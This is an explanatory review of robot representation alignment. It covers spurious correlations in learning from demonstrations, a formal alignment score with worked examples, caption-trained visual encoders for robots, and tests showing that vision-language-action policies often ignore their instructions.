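# Natural language concepts as a basis for what robots learn and for how they report it

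## What does it mean for a robot's representation to match a person's?

A robot that learns from people has to work out which aspects of a task matter to them, as well as how to move. If someone asks a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee across a desk with an open laptop on it, they care how level the mug stays and how close it passes to the laptop, but not about the colour of the wall. A robot that tracks the wrong things may carry the mug well during training but later spill coffee on the laptop. Researchers in human-robot interaction call the match between the aspects a robot tracks and the aspects a person cares about *representation alignment*. One proposal for achieving it is to build the robot's representation of the task from concepts that people can name in natural language, and to have the robot use the same words to tell people what it has learned.

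### Basic terms

An observation is what the robot's sensors provide, such as joint angles, camera images or the estimated positions of objects. A feature is one measurable aspect of the task, such as the tilt of the mug or the distance from the gripper to the laptop. The robot's representation is the set of quantities it computes from its observations and uses to choose or judge actions. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, treat the person as having a representation too, based on findings in psychology and neuroscience that people attend to what a task requires and ignore much of the rest.

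People often teach a robot by demonstration, performing the task as an example for it to learn from. In imitation learning, the robot uses demonstrations to learn a policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that maps what it observes to what it does. In reward learning, it uses them to estimate a reward function, which scores behaviour by how well it fits what the person wants, and then looks for movements that score highly. The reward is often a weighted sum of features, such as how level a mug is and how much clearance there is from a laptop. Imitation learning needs no model of how people make choices, but it copies their mistakes and tends to fail in situations that the demonstrations did not cover. Reward learning is meant to capture the reason for the behaviour and can carry over better to new scenes, but it needs an assumption about how people choose and a good deal of data.

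A language model is a network that learns from large amounts of text and can answer questions or write computer code. A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images and text together. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained further to output robot actions, so it is a policy that takes instructions in words.

### Why demonstrations leave the features open

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard example in this research, in which a person shows a robot how to keep a mug away from a laptop. The path avoids the laptop, but the mug also happens to stay upright and the path is curved, so a reward for upright mugs, or for curved paths in general, would explain the demonstration equally well. Once the laptop moves to another part of the desk, the three rewards lead to different movements. More demonstrations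 help only if they vary the right things, and when a large network learns directly from raw sensor data, a great many reward functions fit the demonstrations. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) attributes the problem to the kind of teaching, because a demonstration is meant to show how to do a task and conveys what matters in the task only implicitly.

More data will not always help, because the person chooses a path using their own features and the robot interprets that path using a different set. If the robot has no feature for laptop distance, the learning algorithm will attribute the detour to some feature it does have. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which uses a language model to repair such faults, distinguishes three ways a feature set can be wrong. It can be incomplete, as when laptop distance is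 missing; over-specified, as when the robot also tracks a bowl irrelevant to the task; or at the wrong level of abstraction, as when the robot tracks the laptop and the person means electronics in general.

An irrelevant feature does the most damage when it varies with a relevant one in the training data, which is called a spurious correlation. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the classic driving example. If the camera images include the dashboard, a network trained to imitate the driver may learn to brake whenever the brake indicator is already lit. The light is an excellent predictor of braking in the next moment, but a hazard on the road caused both the light and the driver's braking.

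Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) state the condition generally in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. Let u stand for the factors that should determine the action, such as the instruction and the object's position, and v for everything else, such as camera angle and background. v carries no information about the right action unless u and v are dependent in the training data, in which case v predicts the action and the network may come to rely on it.

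Large robot datasets are prone to this dependence because they pool many smaller collections, each with its own room, cameras and tasks. For two collections with no tasks or viewpoints in common, Xing and colleagues derive a strength of 4/(C + 4) for the link between task and viewpoint, where C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two collections, measured as entropy in bits. If each collection has a single task and a single viewpoint, C is 0 and the link reaches its maximum of 1, so the viewpoint identifies the task. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and the link falls to a third. The derivation assumes that task and viewpoint are independent within each collection, which is only roughly true of real data.

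The same researchers then showed the effect on a real robot. They fine-tuned π0, a VLA, on data that always paired one instruction with one camera position and a second instruction with a second position. When they gave the second instruction from the first camera position, π0 carried out the first instruction, following the camera angle instead of the words. This matters for aligning robots through language, because supplying the correct words did not make the policy depend on them.

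Spurious correlations can also be corrected without using language. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) had a robot pull a book from a shelf. The correct direction depended on whether another book lay on top, but in the demonstrations each direction also occurred more often with one background colour. When tested against a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, which then fell. It succeeded in 44 per cent of 25 trials. The researchers estimated how much each demonstration had contributed to success or failure and used the estimates to rebalance the set, which raised the success rate to 84 per cent without anyone identifying the background as the cause for the algorithm. However, the estimates require trial runs with known outcomes, which is a poor way to discover faults when a failure could cause damage.

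### A formal definition

In the 2024 paper, Bobu and colleagues turn the idea of a match into a number. Let r(s) be the list of the robot's features in state s, and h(s) the list of the person's features in the same state. Let F be a linear map, a table of weights that builds each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the robot's. Let d be the number of robot features and λ a constant that the designer picks. Then:

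**alignment = − min over F of Σ ‖F r(s) − h(s)‖² − λ d**

Computing the score means finding the weights that bring the robot's features as close as possible to the person's, summing the remaining squared errors over the states, adding λ for every robot feature, and negating the total. Scores nearer to zero are better. In the full version, r and h are functions of a history of observations, because the robot and the person perceive the same events through different senses.

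The formula is based on four desired properties of the representation. It should be complete, capturing everything relevant to the task, and the error term measures this. It should be minimal, leaving out irrelevant aspects that could lead to spurious correlations, and the penalty on d encourages this. The person's features should be easy to recover with little of the person's time and effort, which is why F is restricted to linear maps. A more flexible function might fit better, but fitting it reliably could require a great many labels from the person. Finally, the representation should be explainable. The formula has no term for this because the authors expect it to follow from easy recovery.

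This example shows how the score behaves for three states with λ = 0.1. The person's features (tilt, laptop distance) in those states are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

| Robot's features | Smallest squared error | Charge for features | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt and laptop distance | 0 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Tilt, laptop distance and wall colour | 0 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Tilt alone | 1.5 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | −1.6 |

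With both features available, F copies them and the error is zero. With wall colour added, F gives the colour a weight of zero, so the error stays zero and the only change is an extra penalty of 0.1. The robot with only tilt has the values 0, 1 and 1 in the three states and recovers the person's tilt exactly. For laptop distance, F can only output a multiple w of tilt, which gives 0, w and w where the correct values are 1, 0 and 1. The squared error is (0 − 1)² + (w − 0)² + (w − 1)². It is smallest at w = 0.5, where it equals 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. Adding the penalty of 0.1 and reversing the sign gives −1.6.

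Two variations show the effect of using a linear map. In the first, the robot has a single feature that numbers the states 1, 2 and 3. This feature identifies the state perfectly, so a lookup table could recover both of the person's features from it, but the best linear map leaves an error of about 1.07, for a score of about −1.17. In the second, the robot has two features, the sum of tilt and distance and the difference between them. A linear map recovers tilt and distance from these without error, and the score is −0.2, as good as the best robot in the table. A robot can therefore be well aligned in this sense even if none of its features corresponds to a word on its own.

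The ranking also depends on λ. In the example, any value above 1.5 would rank the robot with tilt alone above the robot with both features. The error grows with the number of states in the sum but the penalty does not, so the effect of a given λ depends on the set of states. Bobu and colleagues used 0.0001 in their own calculations, which makes the penalty for an extra feature very small.

The term has a wider use outside robotics. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, survey work that compares the internal representations of people, animals and neural networks, often by fitting a linear map from one to the other. They point out that two systems can behave identically but have different representations, just as two different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list. Closer alignment also does not always improve performance.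 In one study they cite, models with representations very close to people's and models with representations very far from them both learned well from few examples, while those in between did worse. A high score on the formula therefore does not guarantee that a robot will handle the mug better in a new kitchen, which has to be measured separately.

### Showing people the robot's translation

Once someone has estimated F, the robot can show a person a set of scenes, each labelled with the robot's features as F translates them into the person's. If a picture of the mug directly above the keyboard had the label "laptop distance: 1", the person would see at once that something is wrong. Bobu and colleagues argue that explainability therefore takes little extra work, provided that further tools turn the labels into language or pictures that people understand.

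The robot that tracks wall colour shows the limits of this method. F gives the colour no weight, so the labelled scenes would look exactly like those from a robot that does not track colour, and a person would approve both. Yet the reward function built on the first robot's features could still put weight on wall colour, and that robot could behave differently in a repainted room. A person can learn from labelled scenes what can be read out of a representation, but not which parts of it the robot's behaviour depends on.

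A more basic difficulty is that the formula requires h(s), the features in a person's head, which nobody can inspect. Researchers have to ask people for labels or infer the features from their other answers. The 2024 paper acknowledges that it offers no practical procedure for finding the best representation, and presents the formula as a way to compare existing methods.

### Four kinds of representation

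Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers against that yardstick and sorted the representations into four kinds.

| Representation | Main strength | Main weakness | Where the human effort goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations, with no separate layer of features | Leaves out nothing the sensors recorded | Very large, opaque and prone to spurious correlations | Many varied demonstrations |
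| Feature set, one function for each aspect of the task | Compact and readable | Likely to lack something the person cares about | Specifying or teaching each feature |
| Embedding, a short list of numbers that a network learns jointly | Small by design | Its numbers need not correspond to human concepts | Designing a training task, or labelling examples |
| Graph of objects, relations or subtasks | Readable, with explicit relations | Often incomplete, and can grow quickly | Building and maintaining the graph |

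More structure of the right kind reportedly gives better alignment and performance, but someone has to supply it. When policies learn from raw observations, the designer doesn't have to list features, but the policies can need thousands of demonstrations per task to perform well across varied conditions. Embeddings can be learned without human labels, for instance by compressing and reconstructing images. The designer then has to hope that whatever helps with reconstruction is also what the user cares about.

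Few studies have measured alignment directly. In one that the survey cites, Tucker, Zhou and Shah found that an embedding trained partly on human task data was up to 60 per cent better aligned than raw observations.

A second comparison comes from Bobu and colleagues' 2022 work on learning features. They taught each feature through "feature traces", in which a person moves the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is weak. According to the survey, feature sets learned this way had a third of the alignment error of raw observations. The advantage depended on who gave the traces. When 12 novices gave them in a simulator, there was no reliable gain if the reward had to combine several of their features, but the traces still helped if the robot lacked just one feature. The comparison put the novices at a disadvantage, since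 the competing method learned from expert demonstrations on the physical robot.

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked people which two of three robot movements were most alike and trained an embedding on the answers. They then froze the embedding and tested it by fitting a linear regression from it to the true features. This test is very close to the error term in the formula. In a simulated arm with 2,037 input numbers and four true features, the embedding predicted those features better than an unsupervised one did, given enough simulated answers. With ten real users, 100 answers from each and only two features, it was twice as predictive as a network with random weights. A random network is a weak baseline, although it was the strongest realistic competitor in the simulations.

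These results support only the fairly narrow conclusion that input aimed directly at the features improves alignment when the input is good, and that poor input can eliminate the gain. The evidence is also thin, because the studies come from a small, overlapping group of researchers and none of them covers graphs. In the two studies led by Bobu, the researchers decided in advance which features counted as the true ones. The *SIRL* team admits that it almost "engineered" its participants' representations by telling them what to attend to. None of these comparisons tested features that came from language.

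### The proposal to use language

Language might reduce the effort needed to give a robot's representation structure. Bobu and Peng raised this possibility in a short 2022 workshop paper. Their example was a system for expressive robot movement, whose designers knew from social psychology that valence, arousal and dominance describe emotions well. The robot mapped words such as "happy" and "sad" to points in a space with these three dimensions, so a user's feedback about one emotion also taught it about others. Bobu and Peng suggested doing the same more broadly, with methods that turn concepts people understand, such as language or images, into representations a robot can use.

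They also noticed that much work dealt with how people convey information to robots, and less with how a robot conveys what it has learned. They wanted an interface through which the robot shows its version of the task before deployment, either in simulated demonstrations or in natural language. The 2024 paper joined the two ideas. It proposed using human-comprehensible concepts, such as natural language, both as the robot's representation and as a shared language in which the robot could tell people, before deployment, what it "thinks" the correct representation is. A *report* is a statement of this kind about the features, weights or uncertainties a robot has learned.

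*CIVIL* (2025) starts from the view that people have to share more about their decisions than a demonstration contains. Earlier systems asked them to pick features from a list, label examples or trace out a feature by hand, but most people can simply explain themselves in words. The sentence "Don't spill coffee on my laptop" names both the object and the danger, which a demonstrated motion can't do. But some of what people care about may be hard to explain. The *SIRL* paper warns that users may be unable to break their representation into separate concepts that they can teach, and the 2022 feature-learning paper gives comfort as an example of a quality too abstract for people to know how to teach.

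Each half of the proposal needs its own evidence. For the first half, tests should show that robots with a language-grounded representation, one whose features someone trained, selected or defined using words, learn what people care about with less effort than traces, labels or extra demonstrations require. These tests should use new scenes and people who did not choose the features. The features also have to govern the robot's behaviour, so that moving the laptop changes the mug's path but repainting the wall does not. Xing and colleagues' test of π0 is a good example because it separated the instruction from the camera angle and showed which one the policy followed.

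A robot's report of what it has learned must be faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that actually produces the robot's behaviour. If a robot reports that laptop distance matters most, then changing that distance should alter its choices more than changing anything else. The report must also help the people who receive it. Bobu and colleagues observe that watching a robot rarely reveals the underlying reason for a failure, so reports could add useful information. To test whether they do, an experimenter could plant faults in some robots, give one group of people the reports and another group only recordings of the robots at work, and count how many faults each group finds and corrects before deployment. Some of the robots should give fluent but false reports, because such a report could persuade someone to release a robot that they would otherwise have kept testing.

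## Does training on captions give a robot better visual features?

A robot that works from camera images needs an image encoder, a network that turns each picture into an embedding. Robot demonstrations are usually too few to train a good encoder from scratch, so developers start with one already trained on a large collection of images. Many popular encoders were trained on images with captions, which means that language often shapes a robot's representation before anyone demonstrates a task. Because captions record what people found worth mentioning, such an encoder might pick up the features people care about without anyone listing or teaching them.

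### How an encoder learns from captions

The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a second, the text encoder, turns a caption into a list of the same length. The similarity of the two lists is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

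Training proceeds in batches. A batch of N captioned pictures allows N² combinations of a picture with a caption, of which, as *CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2023) explains, N are correct and N² − N are mismatches. The loss is low when each picture is much more similar to its own caption than to the others. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) gives the formula, which for picture i is:

**loss = − log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ) ]**

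Here sᵢₖ is the similarity between picture i and caption k. The temperature τ is a positive number that training adjusts along with the networks, and a small τ magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for the picture. A second loss scores the choice of the right picture for each caption. Training changes both networks to lower the average loss.

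Suppose a batch has two pictures and τ is 0.1. Picture A shows a mug in front of a laptop, with the caption "a mug of coffee". Picture B shows a laptop alone, with the caption "an open laptop". The similarities are:

| | "a mug of coffee" | "an open laptop" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Picture B | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Dividing by τ turns picture A's similarities into 3 and 2. The probability of its own caption is e³ / (e³ + e²) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. For picture B, the probability is e² / (e⁰ + e²) = 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. When captions are matched to pictures, the probability of picture A for the mug caption is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. The laptop caption is equally similar to both pictures, so the probability of picture B is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The average of the four losses is 0.30.

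Training can lower the average to 0.09 by reducing the similarity between picture A and "an open laptop" from 0.2 to 0. Picture A contains a laptop, but the loss treats every caption from another picture as wrong. In a large dataset, other pictures will partly counteract this, so the effect is weaker than in this tiny batch. Still, the loss rewards features that distinguish one caption from another, and a robot carrying the mug needs to know about the laptop that the caption left out.

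### Encoders trained on video of people at work

Captioned web images rarely show how an action changes a scene, so in 2022 and 2023 researchers trained encoders for robots on videos of people handling objects, with a short description of each clip. They usually tested an encoder by freezing it and training a small policy network on its features to imitate demonstrations, so that differences in success came mainly from the features.

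*R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) used Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,500 hours of video from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. One part of the loss rewards embeddings in which frames close together in time are more similar than frames far apart or from different videos. Another part trains a second network, which receives a clip's first frame, a later frame and a caption, and scores how far the change between the frames completes the described action. This part rewards scores that rise during the clip and are higher for the correct caption than for a wrong one. A final part penalizes large values in the embedding to keep it compact.

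Across 12 simulated tasks, policies using R3M succeeded 62.4 per cent of the time, against 53.2 per cent when the researchers left language out of its training. The gain varied widely, from 2 percentage points in MetaWorld, a set of tabletop tasks, and 6 in Franka Kitchen, where an arm operates doors and switches, to 19 in Adroit, where a hand turns a pen or moves a ball. Success in Adroit rose from 45.6 to 65.0 per cent.

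Even the Adroit figure probably overstates what the captions contributed. Nair and colleagues also trained MoCo, an established method that uses no text, on the same video frames. It reached 54.9 per cent in Adroit, making up about half the difference without captions. In a real apartment, R3M succeeded in 56 per cent of trials and CLIP in 24 per cent, but both had learned from text, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of language. In simulation, R3M still beat CLIP without its language part, which suggests that video of people handling objects was more useful for these tasks than CLIP's far larger set of captions.

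In *LIV*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) started with CLIP's weights and continued training on about 90,000 captioned clips of people in kitchens from the EPIC-KITCHENS dataset. They combined CLIP's loss, applied to each clip's final frame and caption, with the loss from VIP, their earlier method that used no text. VIP treats the similarity between a frame and the final frame as a negative count of the steps left, with distant steps counting for less. Similarity should therefore rise steadily as the person gets closer to finishing.

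The combination lets a robot use similarity to a written goal as a reward. Before the model was trained on robot data, a planner that relied on this reward succeeded in only 1.3 per cent of Franka Kitchen trials. Further training on robot examples with the LIV loss raised this to 20 per cent. When the starting model was CLIP instead, further training with the LIV loss gave a success rate of 15.2 per cent, while CLIP's own loss gave 3.2 per cent, so matching goals to captions was not enough without the information about progress.

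LIV also did better than VIP as an encoder for imitation. To find out why, Ma and colleagues replaced the embedded instruction with an arbitrary code for each task, which identified the task but carried no meaning. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Encoder | Kitchen, words | Kitchen, codes | MetaWorld, words | MetaWorld, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIV | 29.3 | 17.6 | 30.6 | 26.1 |
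| CLIP | 22.0 | 14.8 | 19.4 | 28.6 |
| VIP with a separate language model | 18.0 | 15.6 | 24.2 | 28.3 |
| R3M with a separate language model | 18.7 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 18.1 |

When instructions were given as codes instead of words, LIV led VIP by two points in the kitchen and trailed it by two in MetaWorld. Both differences are within the variation between training runs, so LIV's picture features were not detectably better than those of an encoder trained without captions. Its advantage came from picture and instruction embeddings that fit together. This is useful for a robot that takes orders in words, but it is weaker evidence that captions had taught the encoder to represent what matters in a picture. In MetaWorld, the other three encoders did worse with words than with codes. Ma and colleagues suspect that the long descriptions in that dataset, which string several instructions together,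 made different tasks look alike.

### Spatial detail and meaning

In *Language-Driven Representation Learning for Robotics*, Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2023) tested visual features on robot control and other tasks. To compare R3M and MVP with their own method, Voltron, they retrained both on the same frames from Something-Something-v2, a set of about 168,000 short clips of people handling objects, and used networks of similar size. MVP is trained without text through masked reconstruction, in which the network fills in missing patches after much of an image is hidden.

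One test, which involved no language, was to mark where a suction gripper could hold the objects in a cluttered bin. Another was to locate an object from a description such as "the red bag". The figures are precision in per cent. For grasping, they cover only the most confident 1 per cent of predictions.

| Encoder | Where to grasp | Which object |
|---|---|---|
| R3M, contrastive with captions | 40.6 | 63.3 |
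| MVP, masked reconstruction without text | 61.5 | 49.6 |
| Voltron without captions | 65.8 | 53.4 |
| Voltron | 80.7 | 89.4 |

Masked reconstruction favoured spatial detail because a network must encode edges, textures and positions to fill in a missing patch. A network can often match a frame to a caption without encoding these details, so contrastive learning favoured meaning.

Voltron combines image reconstruction with language. For each training example, the network receives the visible patches of an image and reconstructs the hidden ones. With a preset probability α, it must also write the image's caption without being given it. Otherwise, it receives the caption as a hint. Writing captions makes the embedding capture more of what is happening in the scene, while reconstructing with the caption lets it keep more local detail.

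The table shows the version with α = 0, which never writes captions. A version with α = 0.5 was better at judging how far a video had progressed towards an action such as "opening the faucet", but did worse on some control tasks. In early trials, performance fell when α was 1. Karamcheti and colleagues concluded that no single setting was best for everything.

The two Voltron rows are stronger evidence about captions than most comparisons in this field, because both used the same method, images and network. The network received no text during the grasping test, so the captions must have produced the 15-point gain by improving the visual features. For control in Franka Kitchen, however, success rose only from 33.1 to 38.2 per cent, with an uncertainty of about 5 points on each figure.

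Captions also don't seem necessary for ignoring distractions. In a small test on a real desk, Karamcheti and colleagues swapped background objects and played a cartoon on a tablet in the middle of the workspace. Policies using Voltron and the text-free MVP both handled these distractions, which the researchers attribute to masking and to how they extracted features from the network.

### The same images with and without captions

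The published version of CLIP is hard to compare with text-free encoders because it learned from much more data. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed that difference by training CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million images, with the same architecture and number of passes through the data. DINO learns by comparing altered views of the same image, so only CLIP received the captions.

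They then froze both encoders and trained a linear classifier on each to recognise named categories. This test resembles the error term in Bobu and colleagues' alignment formula.

| Categories | CLIP, accuracy in per cent | DINO, accuracy in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| General objects (ImageNet) | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Car models | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Bird species | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Flower species | 78.7 | 80.7 |

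Captions made almost no difference for general objects. They helped a great deal with cars and birds, perhaps because web captions often give the exact name of a car or bird that looks much like others. The results for flowers show that this benefit doesn't extend to every set of similar categories.

Liu and colleagues also examined pairs of pictures on which the encoders disagreed. CLIP gave high similarity scores to pairs with the same kind of object or the same printed text, while DINO responded more to colour and style and less to changes in orientation. That would favour CLIP for carrying a mug past a laptop, where colour is irrelevant and orientation matters, but the study included no robots. When the researchers built each encoder into a VLM, CLIP led by 7.5 points on questions about text in images. On general questions, reasoning and charts, the two scored within half a point of each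 other.

The experiment rules out data quantity as the explanation for these differences. It isolates the effect of captions less strictly than the Voltron comparison does, because CLIP and DINO also differ in how they learn.

### Recent results on robots

Many VLAs still use SigLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images. It resembles CLIP but learns to judge separately whether each picture and caption match. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that such training does not determine how accurately a policy will locate an object. They cite OpenVLA as a model that combines SigLIP with DINOv2, a successor to DINO.

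Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, compared frozen encoders on a real two-armed robot with five-fingered hands. They trained the same kind of policy on each encoder, with 150 to 200 demonstrations per task, and ran 12 trials of each of six tasks. Three of the tasks show how much the success rates, in per cent, varied:

| Encoder | Fold shorts | Pour | Turn on lamp | Average of all six |
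|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, images and text | 4.2 | 35.4 | 50.0 | 43.4 |
| DINOv2, images only | 22.9 | 81.3 | 25.0 | 42.0 |
| MVP, images only | 54.2 | 62.5 | 8.3 | 42.0 |
| CAIP, images, text and hand motion | 68.8 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 76.0 |

On average, existing encoders trained with text performed about as well as those trained without it. CAIP, the team's own encoder, did far better. It starts with SigLIP 2's weights and learns from about 32,000 hours of video with estimated hand positions. Its contrastive loss matches each image, combined with the instruction, to about the next two seconds of hand motion. CAIP's success shows that an encoder with good caption training still lacked much of what this robot needed. It doesn't show that language is unnecessary, because CAIP was also trained with text.

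The gap was smaller on a simulated single arm with a simple gripper. CAIP succeeded in 77.8 per cent of trials, SigLIP 2 in 72.2 and DINOv2 in 69.4. Each encoder had 36 trials, so SigLIP 2 succeeded in one more trial than DINOv2.

An average can also mislead when one task produces the whole difference. Shin, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Conditions for Diffusion Models in Robotic Control*, report average scores of 60.8 for SigLIP and 52.5 for DINOv2 on five simulated control tasks. SigLIP's lead comes entirely from one task, in which an arm reaches for a target. SigLIP scored 87.1 on that task and DINOv2 scored 22.5, but DINOv2 was ahead on three of the other four. The same team also compared CLIP with VC-1, an encoder trained by masked reconstruction without text. CLIP led in two sets of tasks and trailed in a third.

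*DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (Egbe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) paired a newer text-free encoder, DINOv3, which learned from 1.7 billion images, with a diffusion policy, which generates a sequence of movements by gradually removing noise from a random one. After further training on each task, DINOv3 scored 0.90 at moving a can, against 0.80 for an older encoder, ResNet-18. On the other three tasks, it scored lower on two and tied on one. The published configuration uses only ten test runs, so a difference of 0.1 can come from a single run. ResNet-18 had learned from category labels instead of captions, so the experiment shows that a text-free encoder can support a capable policy but doesn't test whether captions would have helped.

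### Do the features correspond to human concepts?

Training on captions clearly helps on some benchmarks, but the contrastive loss gives little reason to expect individual features to be human concepts, because it depends only on the similarities between pictures and captions.

An embedding might have two numbers, the first measuring "mug" and the second "laptop", so that a picture of a mug is (1, 0) and a picture of a laptop is (0, 1). Rotating the space by 45 degrees turns the pictures into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and each number now mixes the two concepts. If the captions rotate as well, every similarity and the loss stay the same, so nothing in training favours the readable version over the mixed one. Anyone can still compare a picture with the sentence "an open laptop", but neither number measures "laptop" on its own.

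Such mixing does not lower Bobu and colleagues' alignment score, but it makes it harder for a robot to report what its embedding contains. Someone first has to choose a concept, collect labelled examples and fit a map from the embedding to that concept.

Missing information is a more serious problem. The caption "a mug next to a laptop" fits a gap of 5 centimetres or 20. If no caption in the training data depends on the difference, the contrastive loss doesn't reward the encoder for preserving it, and no map can recover what the embedding has lost. Masked reconstruction is more likely to preserve the difference because the gap affects the pixels, but it doesn't link the gap to a word.

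The words given to a model may not pick out separate concepts either. Sharma and colleagues mapped which parts of an image CAIP used for each word of an instruction. The maps were nearly identical for every word, and covered the hands and the object in use rather than what the word named. They attribute this to the loss, which constrains the combined result but not each word's contribution.

Shin and colleagues found a related problem when they used captions to steer the features of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Captions raised the average score on the five control tasks only from 68.3 to 68.9. On a task with a simulated running cheetah, captions lowered the score from 43.4 to 37.5, and the model's response to the word "cheetah" was scattered across the image. Replacing the captions with prompts learned during policy training, some of them based on the current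 image, raised the average to 74.3. These prompts are lists of numbers that don't correspond to particular words.

The best evidence that captions help an encoder represent human concepts comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that captions made named categories of cars and birds easier to recover with a linear map. But those are the kinds of concept that captions name. When Sharma and colleagues tested how well a linear classifier could predict which of 50 types of hand movement would follow an image, DINOv2, which was trained without text, did better than SigLIP, though CAIP beat both. An encoder's apparent alignment with human concepts therefore depends on which concepts researchers test. None of these studies tested how well a linear map could recover a mug's tilt or its distance from a laptop.

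## Do words still guide the robot after it is trained to act?

A VLA inherits links between words and images from the VLM it is built on. But its robot training loss measures only how closely its actions match the demonstrated ones. If the model can infer the task from the scene, it can reach a low loss without using the instruction.

### How a policy can learn without the words

Suppose people teach a robot on two tables, each with a mug on the left and a bowl on the right. On the white table they always ask for the mug, and on the wooden table they always ask for the bowl. At least three rules reproduce every demonstration:

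| Rule | Training scenes | White table, "pick up the bowl" | White table, objects swapped, "pick up the mug" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the named object | No errors | Right (correct) | Right (correct) |
| White table means left, wooden table means right | No errors | Left (wrong) | Left (wrong) |
| "Mug" means left, "bowl" means right | No errors | Right (correct) | Left (wrong) |

As with the mug and the laptop, more demonstrations of the same kind won't separate these rules. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it a scene shortcut when a policy infers the task from the scene, and an instruction shortcut when the policy goes to where the named object stood in training.

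Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the problem as a limit on what the instruction can add once the model has the camera image:

**I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)**

Given the image v, the instruction ℓ and the action a can share no more information than the uncertainty that remains about ℓ. On the white table the instruction never varies, so both quantities are 0. If people asked for the mug and the bowl equally often there, the remaining uncertainty would be 1 bit. A policy that used only the image could then do no better than aim halfway between the two objects. If left counts as −1 and right as +1, its average squared error on that table would be 1. A policy that used only the instruction would still fit perfectly. To rule that out, people would also have to move the objects around while giving the same instructions.

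A limit of 0 means using the words does not help a model fit the data. The model may still use them because of what it learned as a VLM, so researchers have to test how much it relies on them.

### Removing and replacing instructions

Lian and colleagues hid the instructions while training a VLA built on the Qwen3-VL model. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the VLA succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials, compared with 47.8 per cent for the same kind of model trained with instructions.

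They repeated the experiment on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in four suites. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took VLAs trained on LIBERO with instructions and removed the instructions only at test time. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Instructions | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL policy | In training and testing | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
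| Qwen3-VL policy | Never | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | In training only | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | In training only | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
| π0 | In training only | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |

When given instructions, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and its successor π0.5 all scored at least 85 per cent in every suite. The ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so a policy that performed the same task every time would score about 10 per cent. In the other suites, the scene usually identifies the task.

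Training a model without instructions shows how much of the task it can infer from the scene alone, while removing instructions from a trained model shows how much that model depends on them. π0 depended on them far more than OpenVLA-OFT did, although part of its drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar empty instruction.

The problem is hard to detect from training loss. When Lian and colleagues trained on two large collections of real robot demonstrations, the loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. In SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training images, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while a policy with the same architecture and normal instructions succeeded in 55.2 per cent of trials.

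A more direct test is to give the robot a new instruction in a familiar scene. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, which gives new but feasible instructions in the original LIBERO layouts. π0.5 touched the newly named object in 30.8 per cent of trials and completed the new task in 13.2 per cent, but in 60.9 per cent it completed the old task instead. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4 per cent of trials and the old one in 78.6 per cent.

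Some of the new tasks involve objects or movements that the models had never practised, so a lack of skill could explain part of the failure. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the object used in the old task from one group of scenes. Average success on the new instructions rose from 20 to 40 per cent, so the familiar object had been drawing the robots away from tasks they could do.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, controlled for skill more tightly by changing only which object the robot was told to pick up. The new object was always visible and within reach. In LIBERO's Object suite, where every object also appeared in training, four models headed for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials. Two of the four were world-action models, whose extra training in predicting future camera images did not solve the problem. On real robots, π0.5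 went for the original object in 80.8 per cent of trials and the requested one in 10.8 per cent. For NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2 and 4.2 per cent.

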